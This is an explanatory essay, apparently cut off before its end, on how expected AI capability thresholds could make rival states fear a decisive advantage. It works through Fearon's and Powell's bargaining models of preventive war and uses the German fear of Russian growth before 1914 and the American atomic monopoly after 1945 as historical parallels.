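# How AI capability thresholds could make rival states fear a decisive advantage, and how that fear spreads

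## Why a rival's expected gain in power can lead to war

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The attacker may face no immediate danger, but its leaders expect the balance of power to turn against them in some years and decide that if a confrontation has to come, it should come while they are still strong. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. Fearon is more cautious, but he also thinks this motive is more common than the fear of an imminent attack.

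Artificial intelligence is a new source of this old worry. Several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that matches people at most such tasks, and "superintelligence" for AI far better than people at nearly all of them. They also discuss an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress as AI systems improve their successors. If that happened in one country first, a small lead could grow into a very large one, and other governments can foresee this.

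The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage: a lead that lets one state secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the exact phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, uses a slightly different threshold, complete world domination. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use roughly the definition given here and think it far from clear that AI could give any state such an advantage. They worry that a rival government might believe it could and act on that belief.

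A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, such as automating AI research, that a developer or government treats as changing the risk. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI most likely to affect relations between states. Thresholds can mislead, although they are convenient to watch for. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that superintelligence has no sharp boundary, and that reaching it one week before China would not by itself give the United States supremacy, which would depend on the size of the lead.

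Threat perception is what a government believes about a rival's power and intentions, whether or not the belief is true. In a real case, it helps to distinguish what the capability was, what the rival believed about it, how that belief reached other states, and what governments then did. Alarmed newspaper coverage doesn't show that a government was worried, and a worried government may still not act.

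### Fearon's puzzle

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting would eventually produce. Fearon asks why they so often fail to reach such an agreement.

Fearon gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so neither will settle for less than $30, and every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if the whole stake is 1, state A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB, then both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB to war. The width of this bargaining range equals the combined cost of the war. The result depends on three assumptions, all of which Fearon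 considers mild: there is some true probability of victory, leaders don't seek risk, and the states can divide the stake.

Several well-known explanations of war are incomplete. One is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. Fearon accepts that the dilemma can produce arms races, but it doesn't explain why the two frightened states can't strike a bargain. The usual account of preventive war doesn't explain this either. A rising state that would rather not be attacked while it is weak ought to be willing to make concessions to keep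 the peace, and if war will still be costly in ten years, the declining state needs some reason to expect a war then.

Fearon finds that two explanations hold up. He thinks a third, that the states can't divide the stake, rarely matters. The first of the two is that leaders have private information about their own forces and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Those estimates add up to well over 100%, and such overconfidence can eliminate the bargaining range. (In the $100 example, if both sides feel sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them both.) Japan could not easily have corrected the Russians. They had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how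 Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

AI seems likely to produce such disagreements. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing measures of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

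Better information about a rival might not prevent war, as Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem*. In the standard models of private information, a state that knew everything would always prefer buying off its adversary to fighting, however much the adversary wanted. These models don't fit the case of Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became less willing to accommodate him as they grew more certain of his aims. By the same reasoning, a government that learned more about a rival's AI programme might be reassured, or it might find its worst fears confirmed.

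### Powell's answer

Fearon's second explanation, which Powell generalised, is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when no one is mistaken. A state that will be stronger tomorrow cannot reliably promise today not to use that strength, because no court or police force stands above states to enforce their bargains. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, the rising state would like to guarantee its future good behaviour and the declining state would like to accept the guarantee, but both know it will be worthless once the balance of power has shifted.

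Powell describes this as a problem of two states dividing a stream of benefits over time. Neither can bind itself to future divisions. Either can fight now to lock in an expected share of the stream, but fighting destroys part of it, and the share each could lock in changes from year to year. A state that is weak now but about to become strong has to offer its neighbour enough to prevent a war. It can hand over everything it has this year, but for later years it can credibly offer only what it won't be able to take by force once it is stronger. If the total is less than the neighbour can expect to get by fighting now, the neighbour fights.

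Suppose, for example, that two states are dividing a stake that yields benefits worth 1 each year. Both value next year's benefits at nine-tenths of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war would permanently give the winner the entire stake. If the declining state fought now, it would win with probability a = 0.6 and suffer losses of d = 1. Fighting now is therefore worth aV − d = 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it.

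Suppose instead that the declining state waits a year and its chance of winning falls to b = 0.1. The rival would then win nine times in ten, so if its own war cost is r = 1, it could expect 9 − 1 = 8 from fighting and would reject any settlement worth less. That leaves at most 2 for the declining state (in symbols, bV + r), which is worth 1.8 today. The most the rival can concede now is the whole of this year's benefit, 1, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Attacking now is worth 5, so the declining state attacks, even though both sides can see that the war will destroy 2 units they might have shared.

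Without the shift, this motive disappears. If the chance of winning stays at 0.6, the rival could get only 3 by fighting next year. That leaves up to 7 for the declining state, so waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3.

Under Powell's general rule, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from keeping the peace. The shift is what the rising state could secure by force in the next period, discounted, minus what it could secure now. In the example, this is 0.9 × 8 − 3 = 4.2. The surplus is the whole stake minus what each side could get by fighting now, which is 10 − 3 − 5 = 2. Since the shift is larger than the surplus, bargaining breaks down in this case.

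Speed matters as much as size in this rule. If the same fall from 0.6 to 0.1 happened in equal steps over ten years, no single year's shift would come near 2, and the two states could adjust their bargain gradually. This is a large part of why an intelligence explosion worries people who would not worry about ordinary technological competition.

On Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace terms that a stronger rival will later be able to impose. The rising state needn't be aggressive, and the declining state needn't expect an invasion. He mentions the 1991 war over Kuwait, where the concern was the bargaining power Iraq would have had if it controlled the Gulf's oil. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States. A government that expected a rival to pull far ahead in AI could reason the same way without expecting an invasion.

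Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory explains why fighting starts but not how fighting, short of destroying one side, solves the commitment problem. The objection has some force for AI, since an attack that only set a rival's programme back by a year or two would leave the attacker facing much the same choice again, with an angrier opponent. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is close to random. Fearon allows that preventive motives may contribute to war mainly in combination with other causes, by making leaders more willing to take risks.

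### Belief and the cost of war

The declining state in the example acts on what it expects, and its expectation may be wrong. Suppose it is unsure whether the shift will happen. Waiting is worth 2.8 if the shift comes and 7.3 if it doesn't, so fighting is the better choice once the state puts the probability of the shift above about 51%. This assumes that both sides share that estimate. If the rising state thinks the shift is unlikely, it will see no reason to make large concessions, and war can start because nobody offered a bargain that was available.

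The critical probability could be lower than 51%, because 2.8 and 7.3 are upper limits that assume the declining state gets the whole benefit of avoiding war in later years. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising state sets the terms and in later years leaves the other just enough to keep it from fighting. With the same numbers, waiting is then worth 1 if the shift comes and 5.5 if it doesn't, and the critical probability falls to about 11%. The payoffs are invented, so neither percentage applies to a real government, but they show that a fairly modest suspicion of a coming shift can be enough to favor war when a state also expects hard terms.

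According to Patell and Guest, a rival of the United States would have to hold three beliefs to be sure it was in danger: that an AI-enabled decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. If these beliefs were independent and the rival held each with 80% confidence, their combined probability would be 51%, which is the threshold in the example. Fearon's argument suggests that the belief about American intentions may matter less than it seems, since a state with much greater leverage will tend to use it whatever its motives. In that case, the rival would reach the same threshold with about 72% confidence in each of the other two beliefs.

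Higher war costs weaken the motive for preventive war. If the declining state's war cost d rises above 3.2, fighting is worth less than 2.8 and the motive disappears even when the shift is certain. If war becomes equally costlier for both sides, a cost of about 2.2 each is enough, because the rival will also settle for less next year to avoid war. In Powell's own version, war destroys a fraction of everything at stake. Once that fraction reaches a half, no shift in power, however large or sudden, makes a preventive war worthwhile.

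Nuclear weapons can make war too destructive to be worthwhile if the state under attack has second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes the near-certainty of such retaliation as a limit on great-power conflict since the late 1950s. It also protects the weaker side. In an interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called nuclear deterrence a key check on the ability of technologically powerful states to impose their preferences on less advanced ones. A government with survivable nuclear weapons has less to fear from falling behind, so it has less reason to attack, and the prospect of retaliation gives it a much stronger reason not to.

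This protection depends on a government's confidence that it will last. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so that missile submarines now on order would have to hide from detectors decades more advanced than their planners expected. Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent is much disputed, but the expectation alone can make a state more willing to go to war. If the state in the example expects its rival to be able to fight next year at no cost, r falls to zero. Waiting is then worth only 1.9, and the state would accept a war cost of up to 4.1 to act now, up from 3.2. Patell and Guest think a government that feared for its survival might even accept the risk of nuclear escalation.

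Powell also describes the yearly cost of deterrence as a motive for war, one that has little to do with sudden shifts in power. A state that could hold off its rival forever may still prefer to fight once if it expects the war to cost less than staying armed indefinitely.

### The fear of being struck first

A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike. The danger unfolds over days or hours. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than shoot it out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. A bargain can hold only if striking first improves a side's odds of winning by less than the combined costs of the war. Powell shows that this is the same commitment problem on a shorter timescale, because a state that holds its fire gives its opponent the advantage of striking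 first, which is a large and very rapid shift in power. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic analysis in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). He imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think that the householder thinks the burglar is, and so on, and each layer of suspicion seems to add to the temptation to fire. Schelling asked whether fear could multiply this way between rational people, and his first answer was no. If both know the chance that the other will attack without good reason, either that chance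 is already high enough to justify shooting, or both can see that it isn't. In one of his examples, where peace is worth 1 to each side and a successful surprise attack 0.5, a 20% chance of irrational attack by each side changes nothing, and an 80% chance makes both attack at once. The spiral appears when he lets the two sides be nervous, or gives them a warning system that makes mistakes. A government that feels more threatened will set its alarms to go off on weaker evidence. That makes a false alarm, and so an accidental attack, more likely, and the other government, seeing this, has good reason to do the same.

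Schelling concluded that a balance in which either side could destroy the other is stable only if neither can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Jervis similarly argues that a state has time to wait, and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat, if a surprise attack cannot destroy it. He adds that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. Rendall and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that fears of an AI-assisted first strike might make governments quick to attack in a crisis even if those fears had no technical basis.

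### How a perception reaches other states

A third state is neither the leader in a capability nor the leader's main rival. It can rarely observe either one well, and much of what it believes about the contest comes from others, mainly through shared intelligence, alliance commitments, imitation of the leader or the rival, and public speech and the press.

Allies often share intelligence only with each other. Just before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, most European observers shared Russia's low opinion of the Japanese army. The British were the major exception, which Fearon attributes to their recent alliance with Japan, which had given them a better knowledge of its forces. Intelligence from an ally is usually better than anything in the newspapers, but the ally may have its own reasons to exaggerate or understate a threat.

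An alliance can draw in governments that do not share the original fear. A government may back an anxious ally because it cannot risk losing that ally, as the German chancellor suspected France and Britain of doing for Russia in July 1914. Third parties also make it harder for two rivals to reduce the danger of war between them. Schelling notes that two states could both gain by making their warning systems less quick to raise an alarm, but each has less reason to do so if it must also guard against an attack from another state.

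States can imitate each other without exchanging any message. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer reasoned that Britain would gain if it alone built one and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money to end up where they started. He concluded that Britain should build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Patell and Guest worry about an AI version, in which governments that fear being left behind develop and deploy AI recklessly to keep pace with the United States. A third state that watches two great powers spend heavily on the same technology may well conclude that the technology matters, even if it has no evidence of its own.

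Public statements about AI reach everyone at once. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Fearon's work gives other governments a reason to discount such talk, because the speakers risk little by it and have something to gain. Politicians want to sound strong, and companies want customers and light regulation. But a foreign ministry with no better source may still take the slogans as a statement of intent. Rendall and colleagues find that the story of a race has already taken hold in the United States, but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

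## Germany and the growth of Russian power, 1912 to 1914

By the time Germany went to war with Russia and France in August 1914, its generals had been warning for years that Russia would soon be too strong to beat. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways to carry it west, and German officers expected it to finish most of this work by about 1917. Several of them concluded that if war had to come, it should come before then. Historians still disagree about how much this reasoning contributed to the outbreak of the war. But much evidence survives of what governments thought at the time, and *The Perception of Power*, by the political scientist William Wohlforth (1987), uses it to study how each government judged Russia's strength.

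### The Great Programme and the railways

Defeat by Japan and revolution at home in 1905 left Russia too weak to fight another great power. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, calls Germany and its ally Austria-Hungary "unusually secure" between 1904 and 1908. After 1909, good harvests raised the Russian government's revenue, and it spent much of the money on rearmament. A reorganisation in 1910 let the army mobilise faster. The officers behind it wanted more efficient forces that could be used in any direction, and they moved troops back from the western edge of Russian Poland. But Berlin and Vienna paid most attention to the faster mobilisation.

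The "Great Programme" of army expansion was far larger. Under it, Russia would raise its annual intake of conscripts from 450,000 to 585,000 and its peacetime army from about 1.28 million men to 1.7 million by 1917. Six new army corps would join the 27 in Europe, and each corps would have 108 guns instead of 96. The programme was the last in a chain of army laws. A war in the Balkans had led Germany to enlarge its army in 1913, and France had responded by lengthening military service from two years to three. Russia's legislature gave its final approval only on 7 July 1914. When war broke out a few weeks later, Russia had set up one of the new corps and one rifle brigade.

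France financed the railways. It had been Russia's ally since the 1890s, and it needed a Russian attack in the east to begin before Germany could win in the west. In 1913 it agreed to lend Russia 500 million francs a year, on condition that Russia built certain strategic lines within four years. The French and Russian generals wanted more than 5,000 kilometres of them. According to Stevenson, the railway agreement of December 1913 would have allowed Russia to move its mobilised divisions to the frontier up to 30% faster by 1917 or 1918. He cites two letters from Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, to the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the first written on 15 December 1913. So the 30% may well be a German estimate, and Germany's leaders knew about the deal almost at once.

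Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Most of the German army would go west through Belgium to defeat France, then travel east by train to meet the Russians. According to the magazine Mental Floss, the plan's designer, Alfred von Schlieffen, assumed that Russia could not attack within six weeks. By 1913 this looked optimistic. In August of that year the Russian chief of staff promised his French counterpart that he would have 800,000 men on the German border by the fifteenth day and would advance immediately afterwards. French planners had earlier calculated that no Russian offensive could begin before the twenty-third day, and Cvetkovski (2014), in *Railways (Russian Empire)*, thinks Russia needed a month or more to mobilise and concentrate its troops. If it needed a month, moving the troops 30% faster would cut the time to a little over three weeks, about half of what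 Schlieffen had allowed.

The plan also left little time for diplomacy. Russia might mobilise only as a threat, but Germany would then feel compelled to attack France at once, according to an essay in the *Virginia Quarterly Review*.

### The German argument for an early war

Moltke favoured war well before the Great Programme existed. During the crisis of 1908–09 over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, he told his Austrian counterpart, Conrad von Hötzendorf, that such a good opportunity was unlikely to come again. Wohlforth quotes the remark in a part of his study that the blog Roads to the Great War republished as *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021). On 8 December 1912, with the Balkans at war, Kaiser Wilhelm II called his military chiefs to the palace. Moltke told them that war was inevitable, "the sooner, the better", according to the diary of Georg Alexander von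 Müller, a naval officer who was there, in *The “War Council” (December 1912)*. Admiral Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. Müller thought the meeting had achieved almost nothing, remarking that Moltke wanted war soon but had not concluded that Germany should send an ultimatum.

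The Kaiser could find Russia's unreadiness for war reassuring, while Moltke treated much the same forecast of it as a deadline for acting. In October 1913 the Kaiser told the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, that he had no worries about Russia for the next six years. An acquaintance had told the Kaiser that Tsar Nicholas II had thanked God there would be no war, since Russia could not possibly fight one for six years.

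Moltke made the case for preventive war most directly to Gottlieb von Jagow, the state secretary for foreign affairs, on the drive back to Berlin from a reception in Potsdam. (The Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a German civic education agency, dates the drive to 20 May 1914.) Moltke said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that he did not know how Germany would cope then. Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, he argued, so he saw no alternative to a preventive war and wanted Jagow to steer policy towards an early one. Jagow wrote after the war that he had refused.

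The idea still spread through the German elite. In an extract on the teaching site Schools History, Niall Ferguson writes that the Kaiser repeated it to the banker Max Warburg on 21 June. He then traces it from Moltke's deputy to Bethmann Hollweg and his aide Kurt Riezler, to Jagow, to the German ambassador in London, and to the newspaper editor Theodor Wolff. In the form he quotes, the argument was that the Russians were not ready and would not strike, but that the danger would be much greater in two years.

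Bethmann Hollweg was less eager for war than Moltke but no more hopeful about Russia. In another Schools History extract, Van Evera recounts that Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years anyway. Riezler's diary for 7 July 1914 has him calling Russia a nightmare that grew heavier and heavier, though historians dispute whether Riezler rewrote his entries for that month. In 1918, out of office, Bethmann Hollweg told a liberal politician that the war had been preventive in a certain sense. He said the generals had advised that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later.

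Jagow, who had turned Moltke down in May, wrote to the ambassador in London on 18 July that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany with its numbers, its Baltic fleet and its strategic railways. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not flinch if a fight presented itself. This position fell well short of planning a war, though it was also quite different from trying to prevent one.

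In the last days of the crisis, Moltke's deadline shrank from years to days, and the argument for a preventive war became one for a preemptive war. On 29 July he sent Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg a memorandum, which a German documents project publishes as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, pressing him to act before Russia's preparations went any further.

### What each capital believed

Governments misjudged Russia even though soldiers and railway tracks are much easier to count than AI capabilities. Wohlforth finds that most German officials in 1914 had contempt for the Russian army as it was, while Moltke and other military leaders increasingly feared what it would become. This combination is especially dangerous because it can encourage a preventive war, which looks easier to win now than later.

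Statistics on national power don't capture how governments at the time saw the balance. Political scientists often use the Correlates of War, a dataset that combines measures of military and economic strength, and it gives Russia 18% of world power just before the war. Wohlforth tries 10% instead and gives the difference to Germany, which he considers closer to what contemporaries believed, though he admits that any such percentage is somewhat arbitrary. One scholar concluded from the same dataset that the balance had tipped in favour of Russia and its partners by 1910. Wohlforth argues that governments saw the balance as most lopsided in 1905, when Russia was at its weakest, and as only beginning to recover by 1910.

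In *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, Tessman, Peltier and Higgins offer a psychological explanation in which leaders form a picture of a rival after a great shock, such as Russia's defeat by Japan, and then adjust it too slowly. They altered the standard figures to reflect this habit and compared the results with German diplomatic documents. The adjusted figures matched German anxieties about Russia's recovery better than the standard ones did, which they take as support for the view that Germany saw a closing window of opportunity. The match is decent evidence of what Germans believed, but it cannot show that their fears decided policy.

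Russia's actual position was mixed. Cvetkovski counts 13 Russian railway lines to the enemy borderlands and 32 on the German and Austro-Hungarian side. The Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, expected Russia and France to remain weaker than Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917 or 1918, which roughly matched Moltke's estimate. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia sooner than the Germans had expected, but then lost an army at Tannenberg. It did far better against Austria-Hungary, whose troops it drove out of most of Galicia within weeks.

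That result would have surprised Austria-Hungary's generals, who in the years before the war combined confidence about the present with dread of the future even more strikingly than the Germans did. One of the most senior, Moritz von Auffenberg, thought his country had a fair chance against Russia without help, and that with Germany it could defeat Russia, France, Britain and Italy together. Conrad also wanted to act soon because he feared that the army, in a country where some two-thirds of the population were Slavs, would stop holding together. The population figure comes from the historian Fritz Fischer's account, as reproduced by the blog Wiser Today (2007). In March 1914 Conrad asked the German ambassador why the two allies were waiting. On 7 July, as Austria-Hungary's ministers discussed attacking Serbia, the war minister told them it would be better to fight at once because the balance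 of forces would only get worse.

The same forecast was good news for France, and French money was helping to fulfil it. In July 1913 a French financial agent reported that Russia was preparing something formidable. French generals pressed Russia for more railway track and an earlier attack, which made the alliance more valuable to them and Germany's plan harder to carry out. They do not seem to have worried much that giving Germany a deadline might lead it to fight early.

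In March 1914 George Buchanan, the British ambassador in St Petersburg, warned London that Germany knew Russia could outlast it in an arms race and might be tempted to force a conflict before Russia was ready. But he also thought Russia was becoming so powerful that Britain had to do almost anything to keep its friendship. Britain and Russia had long been rivals in Asia, and a strong, resentful Russia could threaten British interests in Persia and India. The expectation of growing Russian power therefore made Britain less willing to abandon Russia, even as it made Germany and Austria-Hungary more willing to fight it. Once the crisis came, France and Britain also had to consider the consequences of a Russian defeat. In an extract on the Barnes & Noble website, the historian Dominic Lieven argues that they joined an essentially eastern European war mainly because such a defeat would have tilted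 the whole balance of power towards Germany and Austria-Hungary.

### How much the forecast explains

In *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and *War of Illusions* (1969), Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had prepared for war since the meeting of December 1912 and meant to fight before their enemies became too strong. He thought they acted partly out of fear and partly because they wanted to dominate Europe. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues instead that major wars tend to start when the strongest military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. Germany had the best army in Europe, but Russia had far more people and land, and its industry was growing fast. Copeland thinks that by the end of July 1914 Bethmann Hollweg preferred a general war even to a favourable settlement, and that he manoeuvred to make Russia mobilise first and take the blame.

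The army's attitude fits this explanation well. Lambi, in *Epilogue Conclusions*, writes that the army saw 1914 as the chance for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. The civilian leaders fit it less clearly. Stevenson accepts that German leaders had considered starting a general war from at least 1912, but he finds no conclusive evidence that they rearmed in order to do so. Other historians emphasize miscalculation. They think Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia quickly while Russia stood aside, or that a crisis would split Russia from France. Many German officials also expected Britain to stay neutral, though *WWI Centennial: Moltke Calls War Without Delay*, from Mental Floss, recounts that Moltke dismissed this hope in May 1914. More recent work spreads responsibility more widely, and Konno, in *Russia and the Causes of the First World War*, describes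 a move away from treating Germany as the single prime mover.

The debate depends largely on how one reads the telegrams Bethmann Hollweg sent on the night of 29 July, urging Vienna to accept mediation. He had just learned that Britain would probably fight. Historians who stress miscalculation think he was trying to back out of a gamble that had gone wrong, while Copeland thinks he was building a case against Russia. The telegrams are consistent with both readings. Jagow's letter of 18 July suggests something in between, that the forecast of Russian growth had made a great war acceptable to men who had not set out to start one. Fearon's view that preventive motives work mainly by making leaders more willing to take risks fits the evidence better than Copeland's stronger claim.

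The forecast alone cannot explain why Germany went to war in 1914. Moltke had made his argument in 1909 and 1912, and Germany did not go to war. By 1914 the deadline was closer, but the dispute was also different. According to a history of the Habsburg Monarchy's war on the site Austria-Forum, Moltke needed Austria-Hungary to attack Russia while his own army was in France, and he regarded the whole German plan as threatened without that offensive. A crisis that began with the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne made such an offensive far more likely. Arms races also do not always end in war. Stevenson describes a similar race on land between 1887 and 1893 that ended in a fairly stable balance.

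Nobody can say whether the forecast was right. The war brought down Russia's monarchy in 1917, the year the programme was due to be complete. Even without the war, the work might well have run late, because the railways depended on French loans and the Russian finance minister had been trying to swap some of the military lines for commercial ones. Germany's calculation depended on the harm it expected from fighting as well as on the shift in power, which the commitment problem makes so hard to bargain over. The generals badly underestimated that harm, and nearly all of them planned for a short war. No government in 1914 faced an enemy that could destroy its cities after losing on the battlefield.

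## The American atomic monopoly and its end, 1945 to 1964

From August 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No other state has held alone a weapon that so many people thought decisive, so these years are the closest precedent for the advantage that some writers expect from AI. Yet the United States never turned its monopoly into dominance over the Soviet Union. It also let the Soviet Union, and later China, build their own bombs, although some senior Americans wanted to use force to prevent this.

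### A small arsenal

In 1945 the American stockpile held two bombs. The official figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The older and higher estimates come from Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.)

| Year | Official count | Total megatons | Older estimate |
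|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The official count is probably more reliable, since the department worked from the stockpile records. By its figures, all the American bombs of 1949 combined had less than a third of the explosive power of one hydrogen device the United States tested in 1954.

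American military planners doubted that such an arsenal could win a war. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that the Western allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe. The allies would try to keep Britain and North Africa, bomb Soviet territory from there, and fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in the Second World War. Soviet planners seem to have expected a similar war.

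Delivering the bombs was also difficult. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe to signal resolve, but nobody had modified those aircraft to carry atomic bombs. Two years later the United States had nearly 300 bombs and some 260 aircraft that could take them to Soviet targets.

Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. In early 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, said the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into agreements. It said the bomb might make victory possible in a long war but could not by itself improve the American position in the cold war. Holloway still thinks the monopoly gave American leaders confidence, above all to commit to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

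### How Stalin read Hiroshima

Soviet spies had been gathering information on British and American atomic research since 1941, and in September 1942 a committee under Stalin authorised a small Soviet project, according to the Wilson Center's *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation*. A summary from the Carnegie Corporation (1995) suggests that Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, did not listen to their own spies' warnings about how serious the American effort was. When Truman alluded to the new weapon at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, he believed Stalin had not understood him. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, it is unclear how much Stalin understood that day, but he certainly grasped the meaning of Hiroshima. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree that put Beria in charge of a crash programme.

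Stalin regarded the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deprive him of gains in the Far East and give the United States the upper hand in the postwar settlement. Holloway judges that Truman mainly wanted to make Japan surrender, and that leverage over Stalin was a secondary consideration that confirmed the decision. If so, Stalin mistook a secondary motive for the main one.

Stalin's government showed little concern in public. Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan* describes brief, dry reports in the Soviet press that gave no idea of the scale of the destruction. In private, the leadership studied the bombings closely. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* recounts that Soviet embassy staff toured both cities in September, and that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, circulated their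 report to Stalin and Beria in November.

The indifference was also a bargaining position. In Fearon's model, a state that gains power can expect better terms. American diplomats hoped the Soviet Union would be more pliable when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Stalin feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure, so he became more stubborn, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders more careful about war and less willing to compromise.

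Stalin had no good way to attack the American programme, so he could only try to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months behind its own schedule but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. Its arsenal grew slowly afterwards, and it did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until 28 December.

### The case for a preventive war

The Soviet test gave American officials a deadline, as Russia's railways had given Moltke one. NSC 68, a National Security Council paper, warned in its conclusions that Soviet forces might be capable of a massive surprise atomic attack in as little as four or five years. Officials came to see 1954 as the year of danger, and by January 1951 some had moved the date forward to mid-1952.

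Some Americans had been thinking about preventive war since 1945. Gentile, writing on postwar military planning, says the idea was widespread and influential, but its advocates were often cryptic because Americans thought of themselves as people who never strike first. Officials who spoke plainly got into trouble. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the remark. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

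Stuart Symington, head of the National Security Resources Board, which planned for mobilisation, sent Truman a memorandum in January 1951 titled *Current History of National Planning Policy*. He complained that containment let the Soviet Union choose where and when to fight while it built a stockpile that could cripple the United States. In Berlin, as he saw it, everyone believed that an open Soviet attack would mean general war, and he suggested extending that rule to the whole world. Doing so could have brought on a decisive confrontation while the United States still had far more bombs.

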